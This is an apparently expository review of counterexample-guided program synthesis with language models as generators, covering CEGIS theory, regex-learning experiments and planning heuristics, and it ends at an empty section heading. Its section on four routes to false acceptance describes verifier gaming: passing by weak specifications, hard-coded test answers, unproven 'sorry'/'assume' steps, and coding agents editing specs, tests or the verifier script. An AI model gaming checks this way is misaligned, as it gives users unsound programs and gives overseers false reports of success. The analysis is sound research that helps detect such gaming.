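# Counterexample feedback loops for LLM code generation and verifier gaming

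## How the counterexample loop works, and what changes when a language model writes the candidates

Program synthesis is the automatic construction of a program from a specification, a written description of what the program should do. Alur, Bodik and colleagues, in *Syntax-Guided Synthesis*, give the classical form of the problem, in which the specification is a logical formula that the program must satisfy. Counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS) is a widely used method for this task. A generator proposes a candidate program, and a verifier searches for a counterexample, which is an input on which the candidate violates the specification. If the verifier finds one, the generator receives it and proposes another candidate.

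The method grew out of work on partial programs in the 2000s, and lecture slides from the University of Washington credit it to a 2006 conference paper by Armando Solar-Lezama and others. The generators of that time were constraint solvers. Large language models, which write programs from requests in ordinary English, can now serve as the generator. This raises the questions of how much a precise counterexample helps a language model reach a correct program, and how often the loop ends with a program that the verifier accepts but the user would reject. Such a false acceptance can happen even when the verifier makes no mistake, because the verifier checks the specification, which may leave out part of the intent (whatever the user wants, written down or not).

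### The synthesis problem and the loop

Write P for the program, x for an input and φ for the specification. The synthesis problem is to find a P such that φ(P, x) holds for every x:

∃P ∀x φ(P, x)

The hard part is that the program must be correct for every x. Running it on one input takes little compute, but *Program sketching* (Solar-Lezama, 2012) describes small problems with 2^32 inputs, some with as many as 2^128, and sets of more than 2^300 candidates. Both spaces are too large to go through one item at a time.

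In sketching, the programmer writes the outline of a program and leaves holes in it, and the synthesizer fills the holes with constants. Solar-Lezama's smallest example contains the line y = x * ?? and an assertion that y equals x + x. The candidates are the constants that could replace the question marks. The loop runs like this:

1. Put one random input into a store.
2. Discard every candidate that breaks φ on a stored input, and pick any one of those that remain. If none remain, stop and report that the sketch has no solution.
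3. Search for an input on which the chosen candidate breaks φ. If there is no such input, accept the candidate and stop.
4. Otherwise add the new input to the store and return to step 2.

Suppose the random first input is x = 0. Every constant fits it, since both sides equal zero, so the generator may well propose 7. The verifier then returns x = 1, where one side is 7 and the other is 2. Only the constant 2 fits both stored inputs, and it is also correct for every other input.

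Solar-Lezama's bounded observation hypothesis is that most useful sketches behave this way, so a few inputs covering the corner cases are enough to determine the program. His experimental results mostly support it. For one sketch of the AES encryption cipher, the loop found more than 1,024 32-bit constants after trying only 600 candidates. But one of his benchmarks adds two 4-bit numbers by looking up the answer in a table whose entries all start blank. There the loop needed as many rounds as there are inputs, because each counterexample determines only one entry.

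### What the loop guarantees, and on what conditions

The classical generator represents the surviving candidates as a system of constraints. Each counterexample adds to those constraints, so no later candidate can fail on a stored input.

The loop terminates if the set of candidates is finite, since each failed round removes at least the candidate that just failed. With an infinite set, it can run forever. Solar-Lezama gives a sketch with one unknown integer whose i-th binary digit must equal the remainder of i divided by 2. For any finite set of positions, some integer has the required digits, but no integer has them at every position. The generator can therefore always produce another candidate, and the verifier can always find a position where it fails.

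The guarantee that an accepted program is correct relative to φ depends on the verifier. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) treats the verifier as an oracle that answers queries and requires it to be sound, meaning that every answer it gives is correct. The paper distinguishes two kinds of query. For a counterexample query, the oracle returns a counterexample if it can find one, so a reply without one means only that it found none. For a correctness query, the oracle must either confirm that the candidate meets the specification or produce a counterexample. Acceptance amounts to a proof only with the correctness query. In practice, CEGIS often uses the weaker counterexample query, and Solar-Lezama notes that automated test generation can replace the verifier.

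Each new candidate from the generator must include all the positive examples so far (behaviors that the specification allows) and exclude all the counterexamples. If the set of candidates is finite and every answer the generator receives rules out at least one of them, the loop ends with a correct program.

Jha and Seshia show that, in their setting, returning the smallest possible counterexample instead of an arbitrary one does not enlarge the class of programs that the loop can eventually find. A generator that receives a large counterexample can recover the smallest one by querying the verifier about small inputs one after another. They leave open whether small counterexamples help the loop find a program sooner. For finite sets of candidate programs, they give a lower bound on the number of rounds when the specification allows exactly one program. The bound is the teaching dimension,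 roughly the number of examples that a helpful teacher would need to single out the hardest program in the set. In bad cases, it is only one less than the number of candidates.

### How a verifier covers every input

A verifier can check all inputs at once by combining the candidate with the negation of φ in a logical formula. It passes this formula to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of values can satisfy a formula over numbers, arrays and similar data. A satisfying assignment is a counterexample. If the solver shows that none exists, the candidate is correct on every input that the formula covers. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome et al., 2026) uses this method for access-control policies, the rules that decide who may do what in a piece of software. A compiler translates two policies into formulas, and if the first permits something that the second does not, the solver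 returns a concrete request that only the first permits.

A formal verifier uses proof to establish that a property holds for all inputs. Dafny and Verus rely on SMT solvers for this. In Lean and Rocq, a person or a program supplies the proof, and the software checks each step. In most of these systems, the central part of the specification is a postcondition, a statement of what must hold when the program finishes. In Dafny and Verus, it follows the word "ensures".

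A specification that constrains a program only when it finishes can leave a large loophole. *LLM-Assisted Synthesis of High-Assurance C Programs* (Mukherjee, Lu and Delaware, 2024) uses specifications called Hoare triples, which consist of a precondition, a program and a postcondition. In the paper's version, a triple holds if the program, started in a state that meets the precondition, either ends in a state that meets the postcondition or runs forever. An endless loop therefore satisfies any postcondition.

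A rejection from a formal verifier also gives the generator less information than a counterexample, because the program may be correct and the proof incomplete. To verify a loop, for instance, the verifier usually needs a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass, and finding one automatically is among the hardest problems in the field. SynVer, built by Mukherjee and her colleagues, avoids this problem by instructing the language model to write recursive functions and sending back any program that contains a loop. A second language model then proposes proof steps, and Rocq checks them. If the steps run out before the proof is complete, the system returns the program with a partial proof, and the user can't tell whether the program is wrong or only unproven.

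### A worked example: the maximum of two integers

Suppose a user wants a program that returns the maximum of two integers a and b, and writes this specification in Dafny, where r stands for the result:

```
method Max(a: int, b: int) returns (r: int)
  ensures r >= a && r >= b
```

The postcondition looks reasonable because it requires only that the result be at least as large as either number, which is true of the maximum. The loop starts with an empty store, and the generator tries simple programs first.

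The first candidate is "return a". The verifier looks for an input where the result is smaller than b, and the solver finds (0, 1), for which the program returns 0, which is less than 1. That input goes into the store.

The next candidate is "return b". It fits the stored input, since it returns 1 on (0, 1). The verifier finds the counterexample (1, 0), where the program returns 0 but the result should be at least 1.

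Now the generator proposes |a| + |b|, the sum of the absolute values. On both stored inputs it returns 1, which is the true maximum. The verifier finds no input that breaks the postcondition, because |a| + |b| ≥ |a| ≥ a, and likewise for b. It therefore accepts the program, which returns 8 on (3, 5) although the maximum is 5.

Every part of this loop worked correctly. The verifier was sound, the solver covered every pair of integers, and the accepted program is correct relative to φ. More rounds or better counterexamples would not have helped, because no counterexample exists. A counterexample can only show that a candidate violates φ, so the loop cannot detect violations of any part of the intent that φ omits.

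The repair has to come from outside the loop. If the user adds the clause "r = a or r = b", the verifier rejects |a| + |b| on (1, 1), where it returns 2. The old counterexamples stay valid because any program that violates the looser specification also violates the stricter one. The verifier now accepts exactly the programs that return the maximum, such as one that returns a if a ≥ b and b otherwise, because only one value of r meets both clauses for each pair of integers.

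Jha and Seshia would call the first specification partial because it allowed several programs that behave differently, all of which count as correct. They treat partial specifications as the normal case and mention the usual remedy of adding positive examples to rule out correct programs of no interest. The single example "on (3, 5) the answer is 5" would have excluded |a| + |b|, but somebody who knows the intent has to supply it.

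### What changes with a language model as generator

A language model does not meet Jha and Seshia's conditions on a generator. It has no exact record of which programs the counterexamples exclude. Earlier failures appear only as text in the prompt, if at all, and nothing guarantees that the next candidate will avoid them. The model can fix the failure on (1, 0) and reintroduce the one on (0, 1), or return a program it tried two rounds earlier. For this reason, Vatsa and colleagues' system keeps a history of candidates and alerts the model when the search is repeating itself. A loop can also run each new candidate on the stored inputs before it calls the verifier. This catches old mistakes without a verifier call, but the failed candidate still uses up an attempt.

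The loop also loses its guarantee of termination, because the possible texts have no useful bound and a round need not rule any of them out. These systems stop at a budget, which Vatsa and colleagues set at 20 attempts by default, so failure is much less informative than in the classical loop. There, an empty set of candidates shows that the sketch cannot express any program that meets the specification, and course notes from the University of Washington give the standard response, which is to widen the sketch. After 20 failed attempts by a language model, the specification may be contradictory, the task may be too hard for the model, or the next attempt might have worked.

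The guarantee on accepted programs stays the same when a language model writes the candidates. If the verifier is sound and φ stays as the user wrote it, any accepted program meets φ. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that language-model coding tools give no guarantee of their own about the programs they write, and pairing the model with a formal verifier is a way to get one.

Unlike the constraint solver, a language model can use the wording of the request. The solver in the worked example could return either |a| + |b| or the true maximum, because both satisfied the weak postcondition. A language model that receives the word "maximum" will very probably write the conditional at the first attempt, even under that postcondition. SynVer makes use of this by including an English description of the function in its prompt, along with the formal specification and two examples of inputs with their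 outputs. The model can then infer the intended function even where φ doesn't fully specify it.

However, the verifier's verdict is the same in both cases. If the model writes a correct maximum and the verifier accepts it under the weak postcondition, the acceptance is no evidence that the program returns one of its two inputs, because φ never required that. The user may not notice this gap for a long time, since the programs keep coming out right. The gap matters when the task is harder and the model's natural first answer fails. The counterexamples that come back then show only how the program violates φ, so they give the model no information about requirements that φ leaves out. Whether repeated rounds of such feedback pull a model away from the intent is an empirical question.

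The third change is that the generator may be able to edit the specification it is checked against. In sketching, the solver can only fill the holes, and the assertion lies outside them. A language model writes text, and the specification, proof and tests are also text, often in the same file as the program. A coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, may have write access to all of them. Some systems prevent this by design. For example, Vatsa and colleagues fix the target before the model writes any policy, and a failed check cannot alter it.

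### Four routes to false acceptance

Verifier gaming is a type of false acceptance in which a candidate passes by exploiting the gap between specification and intent, or by disabling the check. The term describes a behavior and implies no motive, so it applies to constraint solvers as well as language models.

In the worked example, the verifier accepts a wrong program because the specification is weak. It accepts the endless loop that meets every postcondition for the same reason. Some false acceptances of this kind are ordinary bugs rather than gaming. For example, a program might compute the maximum correctly but also write a garbled line to a log file that φ never mentions. The user would reject that program, but its fault is a bug that nobody checked for. Returning |a| + |b| is gaming because it replaces the requested task with an easier one, finding any upper bound, and passes only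 because φ is missing a clause. The line between bugs and gaming is not sharp, and people will disagree about programs near it.

The verifier may also check only some of the inputs. Solar-Lezama's own checker did this for programs on integers, and in most of those benchmarks it covered only the values from 0 to 8. Under the weak postcondition, the program "return 8" passes on all 81 pairs in that range and fails on (9, 0). He reports that the programs his checker accepted were correct in general, but he could establish this only by examining them by hand. Jha and Seshia prove more generally that a loop whose counterexamples must stay below a fixed size can identify strictly fewer families of programs than one without that limit. A test suite is the most familiar verifier that checks only some inputs. A program that is a genuine attempt at the task but fails on an untested input has a bug,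 whereas a program that fits the tested inputs instead of the task is gaming the verifier. "Return 8" does the latter, as does a coding agent's program that stores the answers to the tests the agent can see.

Many proof languages have a command that makes the verifier accept a statement without proof. Lean's is "sorry", and Dafny and Verus have "assume". People use these commands legitimately to set one part of a proof aside while they work on another. But if a candidate assumes something false, anything can be proved from it, so even "return a" passes verification against any postcondition. Lean reports a proof left unfinished with "sorry" as a warning, not an error, so a loop that looks only for errors will accept it. Getting a candidate accepted through an assumed proof is gaming, because the verifier doesn't check the assumed statement. It is still gaming when the program is correct,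 at least if the user asked for a proof, because the user doesn't have one.

The most direct way for the generator to pass the check is to tamper with it. The generator can delete the clause "r = a or r = b", loosen a failing test, or replace the script that runs the verifier with one that always reports success. If only the specification has changed, the verifier may still be correct about the φ it was given, but that is no longer the φ the user wrote. Tampering is always gaming when the result violates the user's intent. An edit can also be legitimate, because tests contain errors and the user may want the model to correct them. To tell the two apart, someone has to compare the specification and tests from before and after the run, because the verifier's passing report does not include that comparison.

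## Regular expressions learned from counterexamples

Regular expressions are a good test of how much a counterexample helps a language model, because the verifier can be exact. A regular expression, or regex, is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, `a*b` matches any number of a's followed by one b. Algorithms can decide whether any two regexes match the same strings, but no algorithm can decide for every pair of ordinary programs whether they behave the same.

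### Comparing two patterns on every string

A standard construction turns a regex into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a string one character at a time and accepts it if it ends in one of a designated set of states. To check a candidate against a target, the verifier runs the two automata in parallel and looks for a string that exactly one of them accepts. The set of all such strings is the symmetric difference of the two patterns. If it is empty, the candidate is equivalent to the target. Otherwise, every string in it is a counterexample, positive if the candidate wrongly rejects it and negative if the candidate wrongly accepts it.

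Suppose the target is `(ab|ac)*`, which matches any sequence of the blocks ab and ac, and the candidate is `(ab)*|(ac)*`, which requires all the blocks to be the same. The comparison finds abac, which only the target accepts. Random testing would take longer to find it, because the two patterns disagree on only two of the 81 strings of length four over the letters a, b and c, namely abac and acab.

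An exact equivalence check is quick for small automata but can be slow for larger ones. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved that deciding equivalence is PSPACE-complete, as *On the computational complexity of JavaScript regex matching* (2026) recounts, so no known method is fast on every pair of regexes.

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, calls this kind of check an equivalence query. *Learning Regular Languages from Counterexamples* cites a proof that no method can learn every regular language in polynomial time from equivalence queries alone. Angluin's L\* algorithm also asks whether particular strings belong to the target. The University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries* show that it needs no more equivalence queries than the target's smallest automaton has states.

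### Learning from labeled strings alone

In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) give a language model the harder task of learning from equivalence queries alone. The prompt asks for a regex that accepts the strings labeled 1 and rejects those labeled 0, without describing the pattern in words. The model starts with at most eight labeled strings. After each wrong candidate, the verifier samples both strings that the candidate wrongly accepts and strings it wrongly rejects, choosing ones that follow different paths through the automaton, and adds up to 250 of them to the prompt. The run ends when the candidate is equivalent to the target or after 12 rounds.

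Many counterexamples expose the same mistake. If a candidate wrongly rejects S2#run, it may well reject S8#run for the same reason. Liu and her colleagues therefore use clustered counterexamples. At each state of the difference automaton, the verifier groups the letters that lead to the same next state into one symbol. The entry S[0-9]#run stands for ten strings, and a candidate gets it right only if it classifies all ten correctly.

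Three further devices work on the generator's side:

- For reflection, the model gives a short explanation with each regex. In the next round it receives that explanation again along with the new counterexamples, and it must say what went wrong before it revises.
- The repair loop tests each new regex on all the accumulated examples. If the regex has a syntax error or misclassifies any of them, the model gets the errors back, with up to three tries per round.
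- The prompt also asks for simple expressions and limits their length and nesting, because models given few examples tended to write long patterns that fitted only those examples.

If no regex from the repair loop fits all the examples, the loop keeps the one with the highest score. Half of the score depends on whether the regex compiles, and the other half is the share of accumulated examples it classifies correctly.

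Liu and colleagues found that models often returned regexes that contradicted examples already in the prompt. The repair loop exists to correct this error, which a classical generator cannot make.

### How much the counterexamples helped

The experiments use two sets of target regexes. The simple set has patterns over three letters, built from concatenation, choice and the star, which means "repeat any number of times". The extended set adapts regexes from an older dataset and adds features such as counted repetition, intersection and negation. Difficulty depends mainly on star depth, which is how deeply stars are nested. For example, `((ab)*c)*` has depth two. The main experiments ran gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, three times on each target. The baseline gives the model randomly sampled labeled strings instead of counterexamples, starting with 3 and increasing to 3,000.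 Every method succeeded every time at depth zero. The table gives the share of runs that ended with a regex exactly equivalent to the target at the lowest and highest depths above zero.

| Feedback | Simple, depth 1 | Simple, depth 4 | Extended, depth 1 | Extended, depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labeled strings | 50.8% | 3.2% | 66.7% | 38.9% |
| Clustered counterexamples | 92.1% | 23.8% | 77.8% | 68.5% |
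| The same, with reflection and repair | 100.0% | 38.1% | 84.1% | 74.1% |

On the hardest simple targets, 3.2% is 2 of 63 runs and 38.1% is 24 of 63. The two methods' strings differ in how informative they are. The number of strings does not explain the gap, because the counterexample loop can add at most 2,750 strings to its initial eight, slightly fewer than the baseline's maximum.

Several smaller experiments, with one run on each of 21 simple targets at depth three, give a rough idea of where the gain comes from. The system solved 4 targets with random strings and 8 with unclustered counterexamples and none of the other devices. It solved 13 with clustered counterexamples and the preference for simple expressions, and 16 when reflection and repair were added. The form of the counterexample therefore seems to matter about as much as having one at all, though with 21 targets a difference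 of two or three could be chance. Reflection did not help on the extended set at depth two, where the full system solved 14 of 18 targets and the version without reflection solved 16.

The repair loop's contribution is also hard to interpret. Each try inside it gets its own equivalence check, so the full system has up to 36 chances to match the target, while the version without repair has 12. Some of the improvement may come from the extra attempts. Asking for ten regexes at once and keeping the best-scoring one did not help, which suggests a wider choice of candidates is not enough. But those ten came from a single reply, and the study has no baseline of independent attempts using the same number of tokens.

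For most depths above zero, the version with clustered counterexamples alone succeeded more often than the random-string baseline and used fewer tokens in total. Reflection and repair usually raised success further but used more tokens than counterexamples alone.

Every model tested benefited, but by different amounts. At depth three, success rose from 14.3% to 38.1% for Qwen3-235B and from 14.3% to 57.1% for GPT-5.4 at its medium reasoning setting. At GPT-5.4's highest setting, success was 75.0% with random strings and 85.7% with the full system. Longer reasoning apparently lets a model learn more from poorly chosen examples, so the verifier adds less. Much of the difficulty came from the required regex syntax and answer format rather than from learning. In one test of prompts at depth one, just explaining these requirements raised success from 14.3% to 71.4%.

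### Starting from a description in English

*Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction* (Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy, 2026) tested a loop called A-CEGIS on 30 regex-writing tasks with one model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Each task pairs a description in words with a reference regex hidden from the model. The verifier uses the reference to produce 12 strings that a candidate regex should accept and 12 that it should reject. A candidate succeeds if it classifies all 24 correctly.

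The main comparison varied what the model received after a failure, with up to four turns per task:

| Feedback after a failure | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None; a single attempt | 5 of 30 (17%) |
| A generic request to correct itself | 8 of 30 (27%) |
| The number of failed checks, without the strings | 7 of 30 (23%) |
| Up to four misclassified strings, labeled by type of error | 27 of 30 (90%) |

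Telling the model how many checks had failed helped no more than a vague request to try again. The improvement came from showing it the counterexample strings, and the sample is large enough to establish this. The standard 95% confidence intervals are about 74% to 97% for counterexamples and 14% to 44% for generic self-correction.

However, the comparison is uneven because some of the failed runs with generic self-correction must have stopped early. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy report an average of 2.77 attempts per task for generic self-correction and 2.53 for counterexamples. They take the similar averages as a sign that better feedback, rather than more attempts, explains the result. But generic self-correction failed on 22 tasks, and if it had used all four attempts on each of them, its average would be at least 3.2. The paper doesn't say why some runs stopped early.

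### An over-broad wildcard

In a longer run, the model had up to seven turns and solved all 30 tasks, after 2.7 turns on average. A second stage then searched for errors that the 24 checks had missed. It tried up to 320 strings close to the boundary of the pattern, made for example by repeating a known string or adding a prefix or suffix to it. If the candidate and reference disagreed, the stage added up to four new counterexamples to the checks and gave the model one chance to repair the regex, for at most two rounds. At the end, the probes found no remaining disagreement for 23 of the 30 regexes (77%).

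One task asked for "Lower-case letter or letter, seven or more times". On its second turn, the model wrote a regex that passed all 24 checks:

`.*[a-zA-Z]{7,}.*`

The middle part matches seven or more letters in a row. The `.*` on each side matches any text, so the regex accepts any string that contains seven consecutive letters. The repaired version is `[a-zA-Z]{7,}`, which accepts only strings made entirely of letters.

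The two versions differ on a string such as 7abcdefg, which the first accepts and the second rejects. The 12 negative examples could miss this difference because the verifier makes many of them by small random edits to strings that the reference accepts. Deleting a letter from abcdefg leaves six letters, which both versions reject. Inserting a digit in the middle of a ten-letter string can leave two runs of letters that are too short, so both versions reject that string too. Only an edit that leaves seven letters together exposes the wildcard. The probing stage routinely makes such strings because it deliberately adds prefixes and suffixes.

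The 77% figure also leaves out some errors, because it counts regexes that the model fixed during probing. Probing added 80 counterexamples, with at most four per cycle and two cycles per task, so they came from at least ten tasks. At least a third of the regexes that passed all 24 checks were therefore wrong on some string, and the true share may be higher, since 320 probes are also only a sample.

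### Exact and sampled verifiers

Angluin shows that a learner can accept a wrong candidate when sampling replaces the exact check. A candidate that is wrong on a fraction ε of sampled strings passes q independent checks with probability (1 − ε)^q. A regex that is wrong on 5% of sampled strings would pass 24 checks about 29% of the time, and it would take 59 checks to bring that below 5%. Even then, the result applies only to strings like the sampled ones, and the checks may miss a rare string on which the candidate fails.

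Her argument also requires fresh samples for each new candidate, but A-CEGIS draws its feedback from the same 24 strings throughout a task. With four misclassified strings per turn, the model may have been shown half of them before its fourth attempt and all 24 before its seventh. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy call these strings the hidden set, but they are not held-out tests because they supply the feedback. The two baselines with several turns were never shown any of them. Part of the gap between 23% and 90% could therefore come from exposure to the test strings rather than from better inference of the pattern. The probing stage could have settled this, but it ran only on the regexes produced with counterexamples. Reserving a separate set of strings for the final score would have made the test fairer.

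An exact comparison was possible and would have been better still. The tasks come from a dataset in *Neural Generation of Regular Expressions from Natural Language with Minimal Domain Knowledge* (2016), in which Locascio, Narasimhan and colleagues scored their own system by checking full equivalence. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy chose sampled checks so that the loop could run without an automata library and so that they could measure how far success on samples falls short of full equivalence. They list exact checks as future work.

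Thirty tasks are enough to distinguish 90% from 27%, but far too few to answer finer questions, such as which kinds of pattern go wrong. The study also has no resampling baseline with an equal budget, so it does not show how many of the 27 tasks the model would have solved with four independent attempts.

### What the counterexamples reveal about the target

In both regex studies, the counterexamples contain facts about the target that the prompt does not. In the worked example of the maximum, by contrast, the generator could read the whole specification, and a careful generator could have worked out what the counterexample (1, 0) showed from the postcondition. Liu and colleagues' model gets all its information about the target from labeled strings. Their baseline supplies the same kind of information, so the comparison measures the value of well-chosen strings, whereas the baselines in A-CEGIS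 get no new facts about the target.

Locascio and his colleagues built the dataset by generating 10,000 regexes from a small grammar, along with descriptions that followed fixed rules, and paying crowd workers to rephrase the descriptions in natural English. Under the rules, "contains x" means `.*x.*`, and "x, N or more times" means `x{N,}` with nothing around it. A model that sees only the rephrased sentence has to guess these conventions. In 2016, their neural network, trained on this dataset, got 58.2% of the rephrased test tasks exactly right. Gemini 3 Flash Preview, a far more capable model, passed the easier sampled checks on only 17% of tasks at its first attempt. The task samples differ, but the most likely explanation is that the older network had learned the conventions in training, while the newer model had to learn them from counterexamples.

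Outright ambiguity is probably a smaller factor. Ye, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Multimodal Regex Synthesis with Complex Structures*, found clear ambiguity in only 2.3% of the descriptions they sampled from this dataset, compared with 20.6% in their own, more realistic dataset. One description in their dataset is "The sequence starts with a letter followed by 2 numbers." This could describe the whole string or only its beginning, and a single negative example, a123, rules out the second reading.

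A counterexample can also pull a candidate regex away from its description. Another A-CEGIS description begins "Contains 'dog'", and the model's first successful regex accepted any string with "dog" in it. After probing, the model narrowed the regex to the exact word, so it now rejects "hotdog". The paper presents this change as a correction, which it presumably is relative to the reference, but a user who wrote that description would probably prefer the earlier version.

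*CodeARC* (2025) uses a similar design for ordinary programs. The model has to reconstruct a hidden function from examples. It can call the function on inputs it chooses and receive counterexamples when its version differs. In one case, a counterexample showed that the hidden function raises an error on certain list elements, which the initial examples had not revealed.

Outside a benchmark, there is no target regex from which to generate counterexamples. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues instead ask a language model for several candidates and compute where they disagree. The user then accepts or rejects the disputed strings. For a regex that should match Unix file paths, one user accepted `/a/a`, `../a/` and `/a` and rejected `//`, which left one of four candidates. Sometimes no candidate survives, a sign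 that the request was unclear or that the model misunderstood it. In the paper's user studies, the method made people significantly more accurate at choosing regexes. However, an error shared by all the candidates never shows up as a disagreement.

### Overfitting and exploitation

The original 24 checks wrongly accepted the seven A-CEGIS regexes that still failed after probing. Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy trace these failures to wildcards that match too much, character classes that are too wide, and missed boundary cases such as the empty string. In each case the model overfit to the sample, finding a pattern that fits the sampled strings but extends wrongly to others. By the definition used here, this is a bug rather than verifier gaming.

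To game the checks, a model that had seen most of the positive strings could instead join them with the "or" operator into a list that passes but describes no pattern. None of the failures in the paper is of this kind, although the authors were not looking for it. The model also had no access to the reference or to the code that ran the checks. In Liu and colleagues' loop, a false acceptance relative to the target is impossible, because the verifier accepts a regex only if it agrees with the target on every string.

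## Planning heuristics checked against a formal property

Liu and colleagues' verifier could be exact because it had the target regex. Without a known target, a verifier can sometimes check a property that the program should have. *Property-Guided LLM Program Synthesis for Planning* (Pereira, Corrêa and Seipp, 2026) does this for automated planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. A language model writes Python functions that guide the search, and the verifier checks whether following such a function can ever leave the search stuck.

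### Hill climbing and the direct property

A planning domain is a family of tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. In the domain Blocksworld, for example, an arm rearranges stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time, and each task specifies a starting arrangement and a goal. Each arrangement is a state, and the states one action away are its successors. Most tasks have too many states to search them all, so planners use a heuristic, a function that estimates how many actions it takes to reach the goal from a given state.

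Hill climbing repeatedly moves from the current state to any successor with a strictly lower value until it reaches the goal. It keeps no list of alternatives, so it fails if no successor has a lower value. Greedy best-first search keeps such a list and can return to an earlier branch, but it may explore a great many states before it finds a plan.

A heuristic is direct if hill climbing can never get stuck. More exactly, every non-goal state that lies on a path of strictly improving steps from the start must have a strictly improving successor, and no improving step may lead to a dead end, a state from which the goal is out of reach. The following task, modeled on an example in the paper, has five states:

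| State | Value | Successors |
|---|---|---|
| start | 3 | a, b |
| a | 3 | start |
| b | 2 | c |
| c | 1 | goal |
| goal | 0 | none |

This heuristic is direct. State a has no improving successor, but hill climbing never goes there because the step from start to a does not lower the value. If a had the value 2, hill climbing might take that step and get stuck, because the only move from a leads back to a state with value 3. The heuristic would then no longer be direct.

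With a direct heuristic, hill climbing always reaches the goal. The heuristic's value falls at every step, so no state can occur twice. Because a task has only finitely many states and the climb never gets stuck, it must end at the goal.

Dold and Helmert (2024) introduced the property in *Novelty vs. Potential Heuristics* as "wet descending and dead-end avoiding". They picture the heuristic as a landscape where water poured on the starting state must flow down to a goal. Seipp, Pommerening and colleagues had used a stricter property in *Correlation Complexity of Classical Planning Domains*, which requires an improving successor at every reachable state from which the goal is still attainable. State a violates the stricter property even though the water never reaches it.

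### What the model receives after a failure

The verifier starts at the initial state and follows every strictly improving step, not just the one hill climbing would take. If it finds a state without an improving successor, it stops and returns that state and all its successors, with their heuristic values. In one Blocksworld task, the arm held block b3 while b1 and b2 stood clear on the table. The heuristic gave this state the value 3, but putting b3 on the table gave 4 and stacking it on b2 gave 6. The model can see from the counterexample which values are in the wrong order, which it could not learn from a count of solved tasks.

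If the verifier reaches a dead end where no action is possible, it also reports the value of the preceding state and suggests giving the dead end an infinite value so that hill climbing never enters it.

The opening prompt asks for a good heuristic without mentioning the direct property. After a failure, the repair prompt defines the property and gives the domain, the failing task and the counterexample. It also includes every earlier heuristic from the run, with the counterexample that refuted it. In the published Blocksworld example, the earlier candidates had failed on the 6th, 17th and 18th training tasks, and the latest had reached the 74th. The verifier also checks each new candidate on the earlier tasks, so it catches any old mistake that returns.

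Another Blocksworld case shows how a heuristic changed over a run. Block b1 sits on b2, b3 sits on b4, and the goal is to swap b1 and b3. The initial heuristic counted two actions for each misplaced block, which gives 4. It also added 2 if the blocks were in each other's way, but in this case only once the arm held one of them. Picking up either block therefore raised the value to 5 (4, minus 1 for the held block, plus 2), so hill climbing was stuck at the start. The final heuristic detects that b1 and b3 block each other and adds the 2 from the beginning. The start state now has a value of 6, the true number of actions needed, and picking up either block lowers it to 5.

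### Results on the competition domains

The experiments use the ten domains from the learning track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, where planners train on small tasks and are tested on larger ones. Each domain has 90 test tasks, 900 in all, and up to 99 training tasks. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* that the largest Blocksworld task has 29 blocks in training and 488 in testing. Pereira and colleagues ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro three times per domain, with up to ten repairs per run.

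The main baseline is the 2025 paper's method, sample-and-select, in which the model writes 25 heuristics independently and the system keeps the one that solves the most training tasks. Pereira and colleagues reran this method with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also tested FF, a widely used heuristic that works in any domain, and a version of the repair loop with coverage feedback. That version shows the model which training task its heuristic failed to solve in time and how many states the search explored, then prompts it for a heuristic that solves more tasks. The table gives the number of test tasks solved, with a limit of five minutes per task. Results for the two repair loops are averages over three runs.

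| Heuristic | Greedy best-first search | Hill climbing |
|---|---|---|
| FF | 298 | 30 |
| Sample-and-select | 573 | 430 |
| Repair loop with coverage feedback | 572.7 | 412.3 |
| Repair loop with the direct property | not reported | 623.3 |

The direct heuristics solved about 50 more tasks than the best baseline, but their advantage varies by domain. In Blocksworld, the sample-and-select heuristic solved all 90 tasks by hill climbing, while the direct heuristics averaged 77.3. In Miconic, a domain about elevators, sample-and-select solved only 7 tasks by hill climbing, while the direct heuristics solved all 90. Sample-and-select would solve 611 tasks, close to the direct heuristics' 623, if someone picked its better search method for each domain after seeing the test results. No user could make that choice in advance, so the direct property's main benefit may be that hill climbing works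 dependably across domains.

The coverage version was meant to isolate the property's contribution, but it changes both the goal given to the model and the detail of the feedback. Prompting the model for a direct heuristic and reporting only which task failed would separate the two. Without that comparison, the experiment can't show how much of the gain comes from the counterexamples and how much from asking for the right property.

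### Candidates and computing time

All 30 runs ended with a heuristic that passed the training checks. They needed 101 candidates in total, or 3.4 per run. Sample-and-select uses 25 per run, but it generates all 25 even if an early one is good. With an older Gemini model, Corrêa and colleagues had found that the largest gain came from the first five candidates. The counts per domain also imply that the first candidate passed in seven of the 30 runs, before the model had seen any counterexample. The study has no baseline that draws fresh candidates until one passes the same check, so it doesn't show how many attempts the counterexamples save.

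More than half of the 101 candidates came from two domains. Sokoban, in which a robot pushes boxes to assigned squares, took 9 candidates per run on average and up to 11. Floortile, in which robots paint a floor and can't step on painted tiles, took about 8. The other eight domains averaged two.

Dead ends may be part of the difficulty, but they don't fully explain the difference between domains. In Sokoban, a box pushed into a corner can never come out, yet the robot can still walk around. The verifier keeps following improving steps until none is left, so the counterexample may show a state several steps after the fatal push. Childsnack also has dead ends, since the planner can waste scarce gluten-free ingredients and still have actions available, but two candidates were enough there on average.

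Pereira and colleagues report that evaluating the repair loop's candidates took 10.75 minutes per domain, compared with 206.25 CPU-hours for sample-and-select, a reduction by a factor of about 1,150. The larger figure is exactly what 25 candidates on 99 tasks would take if every run used its full five-minute limit, so it appears to be an upper bound rather than a measured time. The repair loop had a shorter limit of 30 seconds per task, under which sample-and-select would need at most 21 CPU-hours, about 115 times as long as the repair loop. Stopping at the first counterexample very likely saves a lot of computing time, but we can't tell how much from the published figures.

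### Why the heuristics worked on unseen tasks

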